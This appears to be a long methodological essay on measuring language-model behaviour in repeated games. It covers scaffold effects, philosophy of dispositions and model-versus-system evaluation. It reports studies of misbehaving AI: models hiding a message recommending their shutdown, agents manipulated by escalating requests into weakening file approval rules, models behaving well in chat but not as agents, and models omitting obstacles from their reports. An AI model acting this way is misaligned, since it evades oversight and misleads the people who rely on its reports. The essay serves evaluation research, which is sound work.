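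The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 46 and 29 points. For DeepSeek V3.2 it was 9 points smaller, so researchers cannot correct self-play results by dividing them by a constant. Part of the increase may have occurred simply because the new format applied to both players in self-play but to only one against a fixed opponent. Changing the persona of just one copy would separate the two explanations.

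Affonso used opponents with fixed strategies so that every model would face the same behaviour. This works only if the opponent ignores the model's moves, as one that always cooperates does. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, defects more against a model that defects more. A study should therefore report results for each opponent separately and include some opponents that do not react to the model. It can still use self-play to measure separately what happens when copies of a model play each other.

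The study should also treat each game, not each round, as one observation, because the rounds of a game depend on one another. In one of Liu and colleagues' conditions without written reasoning, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 66.6% of decisions, with a standard deviation of 46.9 points over three runs. Each run could last hundreds of rounds, yet these figures fit two runs with almost full cooperation and one with almost none, so the average does not describe any of the three.

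### Vary components separately and together

Changing one component at a time shows each component's effect in one starting scaffold, but not whether that effect depends on the other components. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that require several facts, so the scores measure ability, not cooperation. The table shows how adding structured reasoning changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

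| Other components | Without structured reasoning | With structured reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.217 |
| Tools, planning and reflection | 0.160 | 0.254 |

Structured reasoning lowered the score in the simpler scaffold and raised it in the other. Effects also varied with model size. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 0.07 and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's by the same amount. Each score comes from a single run of 100 questions, and none of the 20 largest reversals was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. These results are a good reason to test combinations, but weak evidence about these particular components.

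*More Is Not Always Better* also reports that adding up the separate effects of the five components, without interactions, explains 91.6% of the variance between the 32 scores. This does not show that testing combinations is unnecessary, because the good fit comes mostly from one component. A calculation from the published scores shows that tools alone account for about 86% of the variance. The tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer, and agents without them scored close to zero. The formula explains less than half of the remaining variance. A study of games should ensure that removing a component does not also remove the model's means of submitting a move.

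Zhang, Chu and Krishnan's audit shows what can go wrong when a study doesn't test every combination of model, scaffold and system prompt. In a forum about building computers, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 7% of challenges when it ran in Anthropic's command-line tool, and Opus 4.6 declined 32%. The researchers attribute about 2.5 points of this gap to the model version, 12.5 to the command-line scaffold and 10 to the tool's default system prompt. The 7% comes from 1,000 replies, but the 32% comes from only 40 and has a margin of error of about 15 points. The three-part split also rests on about 40 replies per condition, so the 2.5 points attributed to the model version amount to one reply.

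The split between version and scaffold also depends on which changes first. Opus 4.7 declined 8% of challenges without the command-line tool, almost the same as with the tool and its default prompt, so switching to Opus 4.6 inside the tool accounts for the whole 25 points. The version's share is therefore 2.5 points if it changes before the scaffold and 25 points if it changes after. A scaffold that affects only one of the versions would produce this pattern, although chance could contribute with so few replies. To find out, the researchers could test both versions in three setups: without the tool, with the tool and an empty system prompt, and with the tool and its default prompt. Reliably detecting a rise in the share of challenges declined from 10% to 20% would take about 200 replies in each of the six conditions.

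The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), varied 12 features of a situation, each with two to eight possible values. Testing every combination would have required about 7.4 million conditions. The researchers instead drew each feature's value at random and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models in 11 environments. They recorded whether the model did something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down.

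They then estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the chance of the unwanted behaviour, b is a starting level for each model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's value. The method is Bayesian. It starts from a wide range of possible effects and narrows the range as data come in, so every estimate has an interval. Giving the AI an explicit goal multiplied the odds of unwanted behaviour by roughly 1.5, and so did a conflict between its goals and the humans' goals. This would raise a rate from 50% to 60%, or from 2% to 3%.

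Järviniemi and colleagues focus on how behaviour changes between conditions because how often a behaviour occurs in one condition has many possible explanations. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* gives the example of a model that stops deleting messages once its instructions are clearer, which suggests that the original instructions were ambiguous. In a game, researchers could test whether cooperation falls when the partner can no longer retaliate. If it falls just as much when only the date in the prompt changes, the model is probably not responding to the incentives.

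The equation has no interaction terms, so each effect is an average over the values of the other features. A study of cooperation would need to add terms for the combinations of interest, such as history length with written reasoning. If it compares models, it also has to let each component's effect vary by model.

### Register the analysis in advance

Eight scaffolds form 28 pairs. Even if the scaffolds made no difference, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce 1.4 significant results on average. Researchers can avoid presenting such a result as their main finding by publishing the main outcome, the comparisons and the rule for invalid replies before they collect the data. They can still look for other patterns afterwards if they label them as exploratory.

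Registration does not help if the researchers have already adjusted the prompts to get a certain result. Models almost never misbehaved in the first environments that Järviniemi and colleagues tried, so the researchers changed the environments until some models did. Suppose researchers try many versions of a threatening situation, keep the one in which a model misbehaves most, and then remove the threat. The rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they chose the version with the threat partly for a rate that was high by chance. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They caution that the final environments are still unusually likely to produce misbehaviour, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

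A researcher who rewrites a prisoner's dilemma prompt until a model defects should likewise keep the games used to choose the wording out of the final data.

### Disclose the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every published agent score to come with a "harness card" that describes the scaffold in seven layers. The table summarises what the card should include, with an equivalent for a study of games.

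| Layer | What the card asks for | Equivalent in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Software environment, time and step limits | Number of rounds, limit on reply length |
| Tools | List of tools, their format and error messages | Calculators, solvers or message channels |
| Context | Length limit, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory | History length and the form of the record |
| Scheduling | Order of steps, retries, stopping rule | When the model reasons, reflects and moves |
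| Observability | Logs and records of each run | Full transcripts, including invalid replies |
| Verification | Parser, checks of the output | How text becomes a move, and the fallback |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Moves or messages that the scaffold blocks |

The card was designed for tasks such as repairing software, so it has no field for opponents or payoffs, and a study of games has to add them. The study also has to report the exact version of the model. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan found that the name "opus" in Anthropic's command-line tool pointed to whichever version the company was serving at the time, so researchers using it on different days could be testing different models. Versions can behave very differently. In the same forum study, GPT-5.4 declined to answer 12.6% of challenges and its successor, GPT-5.5, declined 40.5%.

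Disclosure makes a result easier to repeat and compare with others. But if two studies use different models and their scaffolds differ in several parts, readers cannot tell which difference changed the result, even from complete cards.

### Should every study use the same scaffold?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that comparisons between models need a common scaffold. They compare such a scaffold to a wind tunnel, which keeps air speed and temperature constant so that engineers can measure the effect of a wing's shape. Their framework would fix how the scaffold calls the model, builds prompts, stores memory, handles tools and reads answers. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and subject matter. The standard would have numbered versions, and nobody would directly compare scores from different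 versions.

Using the same scaffold would remove many accidental differences between studies. For example, the same reply can fail in one study and succeed in another because one parser rejects a tool call with a misplaced comma and the other repairs it.

The main objection to a common scaffold is that it may suit some models better than others. A study that ran every model in the same scaffold could not detect this advantage, because it would have no second scaffold for comparison. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a scaffold that developers had tuned for one model and that scored lower with another. Zhu, Sun and colleagues make a similar argument against testing models in commercial products such as Claude Code, where a rival's model would have to work with software built for another company's model.

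They reply that a standard is meant for comparing models, and that developers could still improve the scaffolds of their products. This addresses the concern that a standard would slow innovation, but not the concern about fairness. A general-purpose scaffold also contains choices that suit some models more than others, even if nobody intended it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a fixed scaffold if the resulting ranking is applied only to that scaffold. They also accept varying the scaffold deliberately and reporting the interaction between scaffold and model.

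In games, a framework that fixes memory also fixes which strategies the players can use. A standard that lets players see two past rounds and one that lets them see 80 would both be fair in that they treat every model alike, but they could rank the models differently.

Researchers can get most of the benefit of both fixing the scaffold and varying it by including one standard scaffold in every study and adding others that vary. The standard scaffold would make studies comparable, and the others would show how much the ranking of models depends on the scaffold.

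### An example report

The following report describes an imaginary model called Larch-2, and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Concerns Larch-2 in the eight scaffolds tested; no claim about its rank |
| Game | Repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0; the prompt states a 90% chance of another round |
| Model | Exact version recorded; temperature 1.0; replies of up to 4,000 tokens |
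| Scaffolds | All combinations of history (last round or all rounds), written reasoning (off or on) and reflection (off or on); no tools |
| Opponents | Tit-for-tat for the main result, plus one that always cooperates and one that always defects; 60 games against each in every scaffold |
| Understanding | 97% to 100% of payoff questions correct in each scaffold; better action chosen at least 96% of the time in two control games |
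| Invalid replies | 202 of 14,400 first replies: 130 over the length limit, 52 unreadable, 20 refusals |
| Incomplete games | 12 of 480 against tit-for-tat, after two retries; all in scaffolds with written reasoning |
| Registered in advance | Cooperation with tit-for-tat, the rule for invalid replies, and the interaction between history and reasoning |
| Published | Prompts, code, transcripts and a validity mark for every move |

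The next table gives the percentage of decisions in which Larch-2 cooperated with tit-for-tat, averaged over completed games. Each figure has a margin of error of at most 8 percentage points.

| History shown | No reasoning or reflection | Reflection only | Reasoning only | Reasoning and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | 92 | 88 | 84 | 80 |
| All rounds | 90 | 86 | 58 | 46 |

The average cooperation rate is 78%. It would be 76.5% if the incomplete games counted as full defection and 79% if they counted as full cooperation. When each was added alone to the simplest scaffold, the full history lowered cooperation by 2 points, reasoning by 8 and reflection by 4. If these effects simply added up, the rate for the scaffold with all three would be 78%, but the observed rate is 46%. Reasoning lowered cooperation by an average of 8 points when Larch-2 saw only the last round and by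 36 when it saw all of them, a difference of 28 points (95% interval 17 to 39).

These data support the following claim: "In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, Larch-2 cooperated in 46% to 92% of decisions, depending on the scaffold. Written reasoning lowered its cooperation much more when the scaffold showed the full history."

These results do not show that Larch-2 is a cooperative model, because they cover one game and three features that the researchers chose. They also don't show that it is more cooperative than other models, since no other model played. The 78% average is useful only to someone who cares about all eight scaffolds equally. A company whose agent reasons and reflects over the full history should expect a rate closer to 46% in this game.

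## Does a model whose play depends on its scaffold have a disposition?

In Liu and colleagues' trust game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when the scaffold showed it one past round, but cooperated in 7% of decisions when the scaffold showed it 80. More data would make these figures more precise but wouldn't settle whether the model is cooperative, because that depends on what a disposition is.

A model's disposition could be the full set of responses that its weights determine, its average behaviour over a range of scaffolds, or a stable pattern in how its behaviour changes with conditions. Or the model may have no disposition, with the apparent trait produced by the method of measurement.

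### Stimulus conditions and masks

Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus condition, such as a blow to a fragile glass, and a manifestation, such as the glass breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest analysis holds that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. A glass can therefore be fragile even if nothing ever hits it.

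According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, this analysis is widely rejected, largely because of two kinds of counterexample, masks and finks. The table adds a third, mimickers, and gives a parallel case in a game for each kind.

| Counterexample | Standard example | Parallel in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking | A scaffold blocks a move that the model tries to make |
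| Mimicker | A foam dish is not fragile, but a person who hates the sound it makes when struck tears it apart | A parser records a model's empty replies as defections |
| Fink | A device makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it | A service switches to another model for certain prompts |

A long history could be masking Llama's disposition to cooperate, but a short one could equally be masking a disposition to defect, by hiding the defections that would trigger it. We can take a glass out of its packing and see whether it breaks. But a model cannot play without a scaffold, so no experiment can show how it plays with every possible mask removed.

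The philosopher David Lewis held that an object's dispositions depend only on the object itself, so two identical glasses are equally fragile even if only one is packed in padding. By the same reasoning, a model has the same dispositions in every scaffold, and the scaffold affects only which of them show.

Lewis also suggested making the stimulus condition more specific. We can say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, and that Llama is disposed to cooperate when it sees one past round. But researchers have to choose the conditions before they see the results. Otherwise, they could dismiss any case where the model doesn't cooperate by saying that the conditions weren't standard. Critics make a similar objection to definitions of fragility that rely on unspecified standard conditions.

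### Everything the weights determine

For given sampling settings, a model's weights fix the probability of every possible reply to every possible input. If the parser reads every reply correctly, the cooperation rate of model m in scaffold s is:

rate(m,s) = Σ q(x) × p(cooperate | x)

Here x is an input, q(x) is the share of decisions in which the model receives that input, and p(cooperate | x) is the probability that the model then cooperates. The weights determine p, while the scaffold and the earlier moves in the game determine q. A model's cooperation rate can therefore change greatly between scaffolds even if p stays the same.

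In this sense every model has dispositions, one for each input. Llama is disposed to cooperate after some inputs and defect after others, which is no more contradictory than water freezing at one temperature and boiling at another.

This account is true, but it applies equally to a network with random weights, and no experiment could count against it. It also gives no basis for predicting how a model will respond to an untested input. In a game with two players and two actions, each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁸⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible histories of 80 rounds. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

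Models often respond consistently to the same input. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on more than 2,000 social dilemmas, 20 times each. Even when people were equally divided on a dilemma, more than 90% of a model's answers, on average, recommended the same action. But repeating a prompt tests only one input, so this consistency is not evidence of a broader trait.

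On this account, the scaffold alone can't be responsible for a system's play, since two models can play differently in the same scaffold.

### A tendency that holds on average

The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that an object has a disposition if it would behave in the characteristic way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A fragile glass would survive a blow in some cases, such as when it is packed, but would break in enough others. Similarly, a model could count as cooperative if it cooperates in enough scaffolds, and as more cooperative than another model if it does so in a larger proportion of them. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate this kind of average across scaffolds.

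Psychologists reached a similar position after a long dispute about human personality. Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* challenged the assumption that people who are, for example, more conscientious than others in one situation will also be more conscientious in most others. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb recorded how extraverted 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation between situations was only about 0.14. Many psychologists read Mischel's book as an attack on the idea of personality, and argued through the 1970s and early 1980s about whether the person or the situation explains more of behaviour.

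*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) applies this debate to language models, because many moral benchmarks assume that models have stable values. It cites experiments in which people became more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics have questioned such experiments or argued for a concept of character that allows for these effects.

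The most common reply to Mischel was to average behaviour over many situations. If the correlation between any two situations is r, the correlation between averages over two separate sets of k situations is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.14 and k = 21, this gives 0.77. Newcomb's boys could therefore have differed reliably in average extraversion, even though their behaviour in one situation barely predicted their behaviour in another.

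*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) looked for lasting differences of this kind between models. It paired each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3) with each of five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The 25 combinations answered open-ended prompts and compared one another's answers for kindness, without knowing which combination had written them. *EigenBench* used these judgements to calculate a trust score for each combination, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves.

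The persona explained 79% of the variance in trust scores and the model 21%. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts. But their formula calculates the model's share from each model's average over the five personas and assigns the rest, including any interaction between model and persona, to the persona. The invented scores below show why this matters.

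| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, model A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Case 1, model B | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Case 2, model A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Case 2, model B | 4 | 8 | 6 |

In both cases, the formula assigns 20% of the variance to the model and 80% to the persona. In case 1, model A is kinder than model B by the same margin under both personas. In case 2, model A is kinder under one persona and model B is kinder under the other. A split of 79% to 21% could therefore describe either situation.

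The split also doesn't show how much of the 21% could be chance. If 25 unrelated scores were assigned to five models at random, the models' average share of the variation would be 4/24, or about 17%. The 21% is therefore good evidence of lasting differences between the models only if most of the other 79% comes from personas that shift all five models alike. The experiment also measured kindness in written answers, so its percentages do not apply to cooperation in games.

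An average also depends on which cases it includes. When Chang and colleagues ranked the same five models without personas for kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three sets of prompts. But GPT-4.1 came third on questions from Reddit and last on the other two sets.

For Llama in the trust game, the answer depends on which cases are counted. If nine in ten scaffolds show one past round and the rest show 80, its average cooperation rate is 91%. If the proportions are reversed, the rate is 16%. The weights are the same in both calculations, so an average describes the model only for a stated mix of scaffolds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for Manley and Wasserman's proposal, since it is unclear how to weigh different cases or compare their proportions.

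Even if researchers agree on which scaffolds to average over, the average can be a poor forecast of how a model will play in a particular one. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares average behaviour to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages could not explain or predict changes in the weather.

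### A stable if-then profile

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that the way a person's behaviour varies between situations is itself part of their personality. Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly towards those with power over him, while the other does the opposite.

One model might cooperate only with partners who can retaliate, and another only with partners who can't. If both kinds of partner were equally common, both models would cooperate half the time, but only the first would exploit a defenceless partner.

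Mischel and Shoda describe a test of this idea at a six-week summer camp, where researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded how the children behaved when a peer teased or approached them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. To remove each situation's general effect, they measured each child's behaviour relative to that of the other children in the same situation. They compared each child's profile across the five situations between two separate samples of occasions.

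The average correlation between a child's two profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. It would have been about zero if the remaining variation were only noise. One child was consistently more aggressive than others when warned by an adult, and another when approached by a friendly peer. The profiles were therefore real but only moderately stable, and they were least stable for friendly, helpful talk, the behaviour that most resembles cooperation.

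These profiles correspond to the model-by-scaffold interaction. In generalizability theory, this interaction counts as error when the aim is to rank models, but Mischel and Shoda would treat it as information about each model. In Liu and colleagues' public goods data, most of the interaction came from particular models responding to particular settings in a repeatable way.

Repeatability is weaker evidence of a disposition in a model than in a child, though, because a child's moods and relationships change over a summer while a model's weights stay the same. A profile that only lists how a model behaved in each tested scaffold adds nothing to the fact that the model's weights determine its responses. To be informative, the profile has to predict behaviour in scaffolds that researchers did not use to build it.

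Such predictions depend on describing the conditions well. Earlier psychologists had often classified situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Mischel and Shoda instead used features that could occur in any of these settings, such as teasing by a peer. The condition "shows 80 rounds" is like the name of a place, because it leaves out what happened in those rounds.

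In the trust game, Llama might be better described as defecting when it sees no history, cooperating when the history shows mostly cooperation, and defecting when it shows mostly defection. This fits its high cooperation rate when Liu and colleagues replaced most of a long history with invented cooperation. It could also explain why Llama kept cooperating in the other three games, if defections rarely entered the history there. On this account, Llama has a stable disposition to reciprocate, and its different cooperation rates are evidence of it.

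Researchers could test the profile. If it is right, Llama should cooperate both after a summary that reports mostly cooperation and after a long history with a fixed opponent who rarely defects. If Llama did not, the profile would need more conditions. Each added condition would make the profile fit the existing results better but bring it closer to a mere list of those results.

Philosophers call a disposition "multi-track" if it has several pairs of stimulus and manifestation. An electron's charge, for example, disposes it to experience a different force at each distance from another charge. The disposition is informative because one law predicts all of these forces. A model's if-then profile needs a similarly compact rule to be informative, though the rule can be much less exact.

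*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) looks for such patterns inside a model. It compares the activity of selected neurons as the model answers 1,200 questions on each of four topics, and finds that questions on the same topic produce similar activity. This is weak evidence of a stable profile. The study uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, so some separation is expected. The similarity might also reflect what the questions are about rather than how the model tends to behave.

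### A trait produced by the instrument

An apparent disposition can also come from the form of the test. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, on five personality scales from a 300-item questionnaire and 24 measures of risk preference, including choices between gambles. They compared the results with those of 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

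Their method relies on items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates high neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates low neuroticism. The researchers describe each answer as:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is a bias towards high or low answers, and ε is noise. The value of k is 1 for items like the first and −1 for items like the second. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who answers 4 and then 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A respondent who answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only the first kind of item would give both respondents the same neuroticism score.

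Scores on the two kinds of item will be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. The correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents that comes from trait and bias, where ρ is the correlation. That share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models.

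Bias also made the models look more consistent than they were. When all or nearly all items on a scale were worded in the same direction, the average correlation between items was 0.61, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, it fell to about zero. Across the 29 measures, this apparent consistency correlated with the share of reversed items at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

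The largest percentages partly reflect weak models. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every personality item, but excluding them lowers the bias share only to between 78% and 87%. The proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones (0.23 versus 0.48), but still more than the average person (0.09). Ten proprietary models are too few to estimate separately how much of their variation is bias.

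The percentages also describe only differences between models, so they would not capture a disposition that all models share. None of the tasks was a game with another player. In one of the gambling tasks, the position of the risky option also depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so some of the apparent bias could be a different attitude to losses. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models have dispositions that better instruments could measure.

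The biases were themselves stable within a model, at least on similar measures. A tendency to choose high numbers is also a disposition, so researchers' mistake is in calling it neuroticism.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) calls such errors "measurement phantoms". He adopts a strict definition under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. He cites a study in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier research had attributed to GPT models.

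Swapping the action labels in a game serves the same purpose as reversing an item in a questionnaire. A model that always picks J will cooperate 100% of the time when J means cooperation and 0% when J means defection. Assigning the letters at random, as Affonso did, would give it a cooperation rate of 50%, which removes the bias from the average but makes the model look moderately cooperative. Researchers can detect the bias by reporting the results for each assignment separately. In Ong's small experiment, GPT-4o's cooperation rate hardly differed between the two assignments when it gave only its move, so a preference for one letter cannot explain most of its cooperation.

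For Llama, the invented histories make it unlikely that a long prompt alone causes defection. But Llama might be repeating whichever action appears most often in the history. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that different dispositions can produce the same behaviour in a sample of conditions. Here, copying and reciprocity both predict defection after a history full of defections and cooperation after one full of cooperation.

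Researchers could distinguish copying from reciprocation by changing what the labels mean just before a decision. Suppose the history shows both players choosing J, which meant cooperation, and the prompt then redefines J as defection from then on. A model that copies would choose J again, while one that reciprocates would switch to the other letter. If Llama switched, its dependence on memory would be good evidence of a disposition to reciprocate. If it kept choosing J, its cooperation and its defection in the trust game would both result from copying.

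## Should the model or the whole system be evaluated?

A company that buys a negotiating agent doesn't need to know whether the model inside it reciprocates or copies, as long as the agent keeps its agreements in the company's own negotiations. The model's developer does need to know, because other companies will use the same weights in scaffolds that the developer has never seen.

### From a bare model to an agent

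Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that researchers cannot infer how an agent will behave from its model's answers to a questionnaire, because answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent differ in inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing.

Their example of how inputs differ is a model that its developer is about to replace. A questionnaire describes the situation in a few sentences, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent in the same position would see chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and an email that mentions an update to a new model tomorrow. Nothing would tell the agent that the email matters or that copying itself is an option. Models also often change their answers after trivial changes in wording, so an answer to the short description is weak evidence even of how the model would answer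 a slightly different one.

The outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers, while an agent builds its actions from many tool calls, each of which may look harmless. Tools also change what a model can achieve. In one experiment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9% correctly.

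An agent interacts with its surroundings over many steps, and each action affects what it sees next. Attackers have exploited this by gradually escalating their requests over a conversation, which succeeded against GPT-4 in 56% of cases in one study. A scaffold can also change the model's internal processing by prompting it to plan or by supplying memories. One simple scaffold of this kind raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%.

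The results on tools and the puzzle concern ability, and a scaffold that helps a model solve puzzles does not necessarily change how honest it is. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model standard training based on human feedback and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. But Gupta and colleagues' mixed results suggest that models do not always behave worse as agents.

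Most studies of games fall between a questionnaire and a commercial agent. The model makes real moves, but it usually reads a short prompt that states the payoffs and lists the possible actions. An agent that buys parts for a factory would have to infer the payoffs from emails and price lists, and might not notice a chance to exploit a supplier. The argument therefore also applies to claims that a model's play in a laboratory game shows how it will negotiate in a product.

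### Evidence for treating the pair as one unit

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, treat safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. They tested office agents in 157 scenarios. In a typical one, a simulated user asks for ordinary edits to files, then makes a request that would leave a file in an unsafe state, for example by weakening an approval rule. An attack counts as successful only if the agent changes the file, whatever it writes in its reply.

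In a minimal scaffold with tools for listing, reading and writing files, attacks on nine models succeeded 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least vulnerable, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the most, at 92.9%. The researchers then ran some of the models in other scaffolds. Claude Haiku's rate was similar in Claude Code, at 24.4%, and Gemini remained highly vulnerable in two other scaffolds. GPT-5.3's rate was only 3.8% in a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the model also carried out fewer harmless requests there.

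These results support both sides. Claude Haiku and Gemini stayed about equally vulnerable when the scaffold changed, which suggests that much of their vulnerability came from the model. GPT-5.3's low rate shows why a safety test also has to measure how well the agent does ordinary tasks. Bisconti and colleagues distinguish a safety failure from a capability failure, in which the agent cannot operate its environment at all. Similarly, an agent that never exploits its partners because most of its moves are invalid should not be counted as playing fairly.

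The environment is a third element besides the model and the scaffold, and in a game it includes the rules and the other players. A test against tit-for-tat therefore measures how a system behaves with one kind of partner. A buyer whose agent will meet more trusting partners needs a different test.

Lewis (2026) argues in *Same Model, Different Harness* that evaluations of coding agents should treat the model and harness together as the solver. Lewis compared two configurations of one harness, both running Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the same weights. The first showed the model the whole conversation and stopped when the conversation no longer fitted into the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command.

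With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks in the first configuration and 72 in the second. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations gave similar results, so the scaffold mattered more when the window was small. The second configuration also helped three other models with the smaller window. These differences are a good reason to name the scaffold when reporting any score.

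Systems with equal scores can behave differently. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) tested four compact open models in five coding harnesses on 413 software issues. With a Qwen model, two of the harnesses solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. The choice between them would matter to a buyer whose issues resemble those that only one harness solved.

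 A buyer whose problems resemble one of those groups would care which harness it got.

Chance may explain part of such differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as repeating a run did. Where the data allowed an upper bound on the difference between two harnesses, that bound was 2 to 5 percentage points. But the OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. A model's score will therefore often be similar across mature coding harnesses, but a buyer cannot know in advance whether a particular pairing of model and harness is an exception.

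Vats and Golev also want researchers to compare model-harness pairs, even though success rates in their experiment differed little. Their reason is that agents in some harnesses spent many more turns without editing a file or giving a new command, and users have to supervise those turns.

### The case for evaluating the model

A developer that releases a model's weights, or sells access to it through a programming interface (API), cannot test every system that others will build with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the company that trains a model neither develops nor controls most of the scaffolds around it, so good behaviour learned in one scaffold during training may not appear in another. Their objection to testing bare models is therefore also a reason to test a model in many scaffolds, because the developer must decide whether to release it before most of these systems exist.

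Evidence about models also saves work. Ten models and 40 scaffolds form 400 systems. If the effects of models and scaffolds added up, 49 numbers would describe all 400 systems: one overall level, nine differences between models and 39 between scaffolds. Researchers could then test a new scaffold with a few models and predict its results with the others, much as Ge and colleagues did for coding tasks. Interactions between models and scaffolds make such predictions less accurate, but the alternative is to test every pair.

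Scaffolds also change often. Whenever a company edits a prompt, adds a tool or lengthens the agent's memory, it creates a new system, and the old test results may no longer apply. Knowing how the model behaves can help the company decide which changes need a new test. For example, if the model is known to stop cooperating when it sees a long history, retesting is more urgent after lengthening the memory than after changing the greeting.

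The case for evaluating the model is clearest when the question is about training, because training changes only the weights. To test whether a training method makes a model more cooperative, a developer has to compare the model before and after training, using the same scaffolds. Using only one scaffold is risky because the training may have taught the model to respond to that scaffold's wording. Testing only in chat is also risky, as MacDiarmid and colleagues' result shows.

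A decision to release weights depends on the worst cases as well as the average. Suppose a model exploits its partners badly in 5% of the scaffolds that people will build. A developer that tests ten scaffolds at random has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all of them. It would need to test 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. People who want a model to misbehave will look for a suitable scaffold instead of picking one at random, so the developer should search for such scaffolds too.

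### Fixes outside the weights

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, show that a description of a model may not fit a system that uses it. In two tests, both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety report, notes that both models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

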